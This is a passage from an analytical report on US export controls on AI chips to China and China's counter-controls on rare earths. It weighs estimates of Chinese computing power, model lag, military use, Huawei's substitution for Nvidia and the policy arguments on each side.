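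That may help explain a report in CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not cleared them for import. The number looks too high, since Nvidia probably sold only about 80,000 H200s to China in its latest quarter.

China also controls materials used in computing equipment. Manufacturers use gallium in the lasers of some optical transceivers, germanium in optical fibre, and rare-earth magnets in hard disks and cooling fans. Erbium, another rare earth, amplifies signals in long-distance fibre links. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

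| Chinese measure | Main restriction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | General ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, including erbium, and for some foreign-made products | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

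China's October 2025 rare earth controls resembled the American rules that China calls illegitimate. Some goods made abroad would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, compared with the usual American de minimis limit of 25 per cent. Beijing suspended the controls after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

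When BIS issued its remote-access rule, the Chinese foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. But a week later, the same ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony by two months. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese researcher who described this as goodwill. Because the extension is short, China can also threaten to restore the ban in the next round of talks.

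China's export controls, like American ones, are evaded through third countries. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico had risen sharply after the Chinese ban, and that some of the material appeared to be Chinese.

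## Testing whether the controls have worked

Even perfectly enforced controls could fail to achieve their aims. American officials have pursued at least four: to limit China's computing power, to keep its AI models behind, to deny advanced computing to its armed forces, and to keep customers dependent on American suppliers. These aims partly conflict, because a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has less computing power now but more reason to buy Huawei's.

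| Aim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Less computing power in China | AI chips that Chinese companies own, rent or smuggle | The chips they would have had if sales had stayed free |
| Weaker Chinese models | Months behind the best American model | The lag with the same engineers and more chips |
| Less military use | Systems that the armed forces build or run on restricted chips | What they would have built without restrictions |
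| Dependence on American suppliers | The American share of Chinese purchases | The share if Beijing had pursued self-sufficiency without the controls |

Nobody can observe what the right-hand column describes, so any judgment of whether the controls have worked depends partly on a guess about it. The guess is easiest for computing power, because sales before the controls provide a baseline.

### Computing power

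Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. They divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, a method that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes and Epoch AI also uses. The result leaves out memory, connections between chips, and software.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power run from about 5 to 11 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, while Google alone had about 25 per cent. That estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and finds that 72 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China about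 11 per cent when measured by electricity, probably because Huawei's chips and older Nvidia ones use more electricity for the same amount of computation.

All these figures may be too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their data on Chinese AI computing as lower bounds because so little information is public. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

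China is not short of data-centre buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. China's capacity is 43 per cent of the US total, a far higher ratio than for AI chips.

The controls have almost certainly left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have. Nvidia used to put China's share of its data-centre revenue at 20 to 25 per cent. Epoch AI expects the company to ship about 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, so the same share would have given China roughly 4.6 to 5.8 million. Huawei will make about 880,000 that year. The comparison is rough, because American companies have increased their spending so fast that China's share would probably have fallen anyway. But even 10 per cent of Nvidia's output would be more than two and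 a half times Huawei's.

| Epoch AI's median estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100 equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100 equivalents, 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM | about 1 million | nearly 100 million |

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4 bits. Part of the difference comes from manufacturing. Controls on lithography machines limit SMIC, the Chinese foundry that Huawei relies on, to about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's next chips fits about 224 million.

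The supply of memory limits how many AI chips China can make. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US restricted its export in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 have Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower ordinary memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

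### One Chinese site against the largest American one

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres with the largest in the world. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

Huawei does not publish the number of chips at Horinger, so the researchers estimated it from the cooling equipment. They bought satellite images, identified the cooling towers and chillers, and estimated how much heat these could remove. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much power the servers can draw. Four buildings had dense enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. The researchers concluded that three buildings were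 running, partly because the images showed water vapour and moving fans. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

Inferring the chips from the power is the least certain step, because satellite images do not show what is inside the servers. The researchers' 90 per cent confidence range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. Even the top of the range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

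A comparison of single sites also makes China look weaker than it is. Two other Chinese data centres may match or slightly exceed Horinger. By the customs estimate, China as a whole has about a seventh of the American total, twice the Horinger ratio. Horinger is better evidence of inefficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the working buildings at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, whereas an ordinary eight-chip H100 server needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

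### The lag between Chinese and American models

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

Other comparisons use percentages. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, a record low, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The state-owned China Daily gave about 3 per cent in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

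A small gap in test scores can mean a large difference in error rates. A model that answers 85 per cent of questions correctly makes 50 per cent more mistakes than one that answers 90 per cent correctly. The size of the gap also depends on the test. In July 2026 American and British government testers gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 32.2 per cent for cyber attacks, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models (Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

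Chinese developers have complained of chip shortages for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders tempered expectations of overtaking the United States. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in 2026 that serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. These complaints fit the estimates of China's chip supply, though developers who want state support have some reason to exaggerate a shortage.

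DeepSeek has moved some of its work to Huawei chips. In December 2026 it said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) mentions a reported plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version with faster memory, in Inner Mongolia. These would equal about 80,000 H100s, the same as Horinger today. The plan would also take half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

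Huawei's hardware is better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. Its 950DT chip has about half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 and probably costs about half as much, so the two offer similar value for work limited by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

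### Why the lag cannot settle the question

A narrow lag would show that the controls had failed only if Chinese developers had achieved it without the restricted chips, and many had not. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s that Nvidia had sold lawfully. In February 2026 an American official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which it could not lawfully have bought (EximGuru's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)). The official did not say how the government knew. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents suggest that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. If these reports are right, the lag is narrow partly because enforcement was weak.

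Training one good model also takes only a small share of a country's chips. If Horinger's chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the site could perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4 in about six months. Colossus 2 could do it in two weeks. Both countries could therefore have such a model, but the American company could try a dozen designs in the time its rival took to test one. Chinese developers can also copy published methods or train on the answers of American models, so they need to run fewer experiments.

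A wide Chinese lag would not prove that the controls worked either. American companies spend more and increasingly use their own models to do research, so they might have pulled ahead even if Chinese companies could have bought any chip. Chinese models already trailed in 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy H800s, which did AI arithmetic as fast as H100s.

A shortage of chips should limit how much AI a country can supply more than it limits the quality of its best model. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and weaker foreign demand may explain part of this revenue gap, but its size is closer to the gap in computing power than to the gap in test scores.

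The next two years should allow a cleaner comparison. Huawei's stockpiled memory is running out, and the remote-access rule restricts access to the rented chips that have made up for much of the shortage. If the controls matter for model quality, the lag should grow as these supplies shrink. If it stays near seven months, chips are probably less of a constraint than defenders of the controls believe.

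### Military use

Chinese universities, government bodies and military units publish some of their tenders and contracts, and investigators search them for restricted chips. In January 2024 Reuters reported that the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List, had bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a deep-learning model. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked at six months of government records. It counted only chips named in the available documents and trade data, and concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the true volume.

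Such documents can prove that chips got past the controls, and can name the chip, the buyer, the quantity and sometimes the purpose. But a tender shows only that someone wanted a chip, so investigators need a contract or delivery record to show that it arrived. Secret purchases do not appear in these documents, and a military unit that rents computing power may publish a service contract that names no chips.

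Counting the records over time would not show whether the controls were working, because buyers who know that foreigners read their tenders have good reason to write "AI server" instead of "Nvidia H100". Mentions of Nvidia chips could therefore fall even if purchases of them rose.

The records also cannot show what the armed forces failed to build. The clearest documented effect is still only a delay to the Tianhe-2 upgrade after the 2015 listing. A national shortage would hinder large simulations or command-wide language models more than small image-recognition systems. American intelligence agencies may know whether the controls have prevented such work, but the public evidence does not show whether they have.

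### Chinese substitutes

The controls have done worst at keeping China dependent on American suppliers. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Huawei became the largest source of AI computing power in China during 2025, measured by rated speed. Epoch AI attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after Washington tightened controls on the H20.

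Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that the company's AI chips were outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), although Huawei conceded that figures for Nvidia's market share were hard to collect. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) cites analysts who expect Chinese chips to take nearly the whole market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, also expects both companies to gain from Nvidia's retreat.

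A supplier can hold 90 per cent of a market that is still badly short of chips. Hart reports that China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. If the ministry is counting 16-bit operations, the target equals the computing power of about 9.9 million H100s, less than half of what Nvidia will ship in 2026.

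Chinese chips also depended on foreign parts until recently. The Ascend 910C used processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Software ties developers to Nvidia as well. Epoch AI describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. In 2025 SemiAnalysis found that Western hardware still produced most of DeepSeek's output.

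It is hard to say how much the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking, because Beijing had already set up a national fund for the industry in 2014. The effect is probably largest in memory. Chinese chip designers that cannot import high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have to buy it from CXMT, the country's main memory maker, which gives CXMT customers even though foreign rivals make better HBM. Analysts expect CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI projects that Chinese HBM alone would support output equal to only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's that year.

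### Costs to American companies

Nvidia's accounts show a direct loss of $4 billion in H20 sales in the quarter that ended in July 2025 compared with the previous quarter, and no H20 sales to China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of H20s outside China. The $4 billion loss equalled about 12 per cent of Nvidia's $33.8 billion revenue from data-centre processors that quarter, but this revenue fell by only 1 per cent from the previous quarter because other sales grew.

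The loss would be larger in a weaker market. Customers elsewhere buy almost everything TSMC can make, so most chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China go to other buyers. If the AI boom ended, the Chinese market would be much harder to replace.

The best econometric evidence covers export controls on Chinese companies in general. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under controls. The suppliers' shares lost about 2.5 per cent relative to what the market would have predicted, or $130 billion in total. Their profitability, bank borrowing and employment also fell. The suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, but the study found no sign that they replaced them with customers at home or in allied countries. The fall in share prices measures what investors feared.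 The study also ends before most of the AI boom, so its results fit ordinary suppliers better than Nvidia.

Compliance costs are harder to estimate. BIS estimated that the 2022 controls would add 1,600 applications a year, and that each application under the January 2026 rule would take about 17 minutes. Together, these estimates imply only about 450 hours a year, which leaves out most of the work of investigating owners, checking data centres and hiring lawyers. The burden is heaviest for small exporters because they must learn the same rules as large companies such as Nvidia.

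### The case for tight controls

Supporters of tight controls believe the American lead in computing matters most in the next few years. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains their reasoning. AI already helps build better AI, and a model that could design its successors without human help might give its owner a decisive lead. Anthropic and its allies argue that the United States must use its advantage before such a model exists. They also want leading laboratories to develop the most dangerous systems more slowly, which they think is safe only if China slows down too.

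Janet Egan of CNAS told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been "the primary constraint on China's AI progress". The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. It added that Huawei could not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many AI chips.

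The estimates of Huawei's output support the general argument but not the hundredfold figure. By Epoch AI's main estimate, Huawei would need to increase its output only 13-fold to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. The hundredfold figure is about right if one counts only chips with Chinese HBM, for which the gap in computing power is almost 200-fold.

Rhodium Group modelled how far US policy could change the balance of computing power between the United States and China. In one scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, it stops smuggling, restricts remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use in each scenario.

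| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tight enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The 2027 figures fit Grunewald's estimate, because a country that lost almost half of its computing power would face nearly twice the gap. The 2030 figures depend on how quickly Chinese chipmaking grows, which the table treats as separate from policy. If tight enforcement makes it grow quickly, the right comparison is between fast growth with tight controls and slow growth with rental. The gap is then fivefold in both cases, and the controls have gained only a few years. Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough before 2030 will accept almost any downside to gain those years, while someone who expects steady progress will consider the gain modest.

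### The case for selling older chips

Jensen Huang and other supporters of selling chips to China argue that tighter controls speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China on American hardware. They regard AI as an ordinary technology that will improve gradually, so they value a foreign customer base more than a short lead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. SemiAnalysis reports that he also said China would resume shipments of important materials only if Nvidia's sales resumed, which made the chips part of a wider bargain.

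Some evidence supports this idea. Chinese companies ordered H20s in very large numbers before April 2025, and DeepSeek's trouble with training shows that switching chips is difficult. Huawei took the lead only after the official supply of H20s stopped.

The events after the two decisions to sell are less encouraging. Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again in July 2025, but within weeks Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the chip's security, and Nvidia's next forecast assumed no H20 sales to China. When the United States approved the H200, Chinese customs officials at first blocked it, according to TIME. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached the mainland by mid-November 2026, a week before Nvidia stopped supplying them. That is just over 1 per cent of the three million that the Council on Foreign Relations had warned about. Nvidia's revenue suggests that it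 sold perhaps twice as many as Grunewald's estimate, and some of the rest may be in Hong Kong or abroad.

Supporters of sales can reasonably answer that nobody has tested their policy properly. Chinese companies that watched Washington ban the H20, allow it and then take a share of the revenue had good reason to distrust American supply. But Beijing also had its own policy of admitting enough H200s to relieve a shortage while keeping most of the market for Chinese suppliers, which is close to the opposite of depending on American chips.

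The Institute for Progress raised another objection when Nvidia wanted to sell China the B30A, a weaker Blackwell chip. It argued that American sales displace Huawei's only if Huawei has chips it cannot sell, and that Huawei cannot make enough to meet demand. Each imported chip therefore adds to China's computing power, while state purchasing maintains demand for Huawei's chips. This objection is strong in 2026, when memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can make. It will weaken if CXMT expands memory production as planned, because an imported chip could then replace a Huawei sale.

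Rhodium Group's rental scenario is a stronger version of the dependence argument because a cloud provider can withdraw access. A seller can only threaten to withhold the next chip, and that threat matters only until China has a substitute. But the scenario works only if smuggling and unregulated rentals end, because customers who can get computing power elsewhere don't depend on the provider.

### The case for dropping most controls

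Huang called the export controls "a failure" in May 2025. Critics who would drop most of them argue that the controls have made American companies lose their position in a large market, funded the suppliers that will replace them there, and failed to stop Chinese models from coming close to American ones. According to Geopolitechs, a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the curbs on computing power.

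The production estimates contradict the executive's claim. Companies that had overcome the shortage would not rent banned servers from a drone distributor, as Moonshot did according to the financing documents, or design half of their new chips around slower memory. The problems with the lag described above weaken the claim that similar models prove the controls have failed.

The argument is stronger when it rests on costs and uncertainty. The harm to suppliers can be measured, Chinese chipmaking is visibly growing, and no public evidence shows that the controls have prevented a particular military use. A government that had to justify the controls by their results would struggle to show that they had achieved that aim. Critics can add that the commercial loss will grow as Huawei begins to compete in other countries.

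Dropping most controls would restore Nvidia's sales, but if the limits on HBM and chipmaking equipment went as well, Huawei could buy Korean memory and TSMC's best manufacturing, and its output would no longer depend on CXMT and SMIC. Critics of the controls expect Chinese customers to choose Nvidia's better chips and leave Huawei without a market. Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 suggests that it would not allow this, so China could end up with both American chips and a much stronger Huawei.
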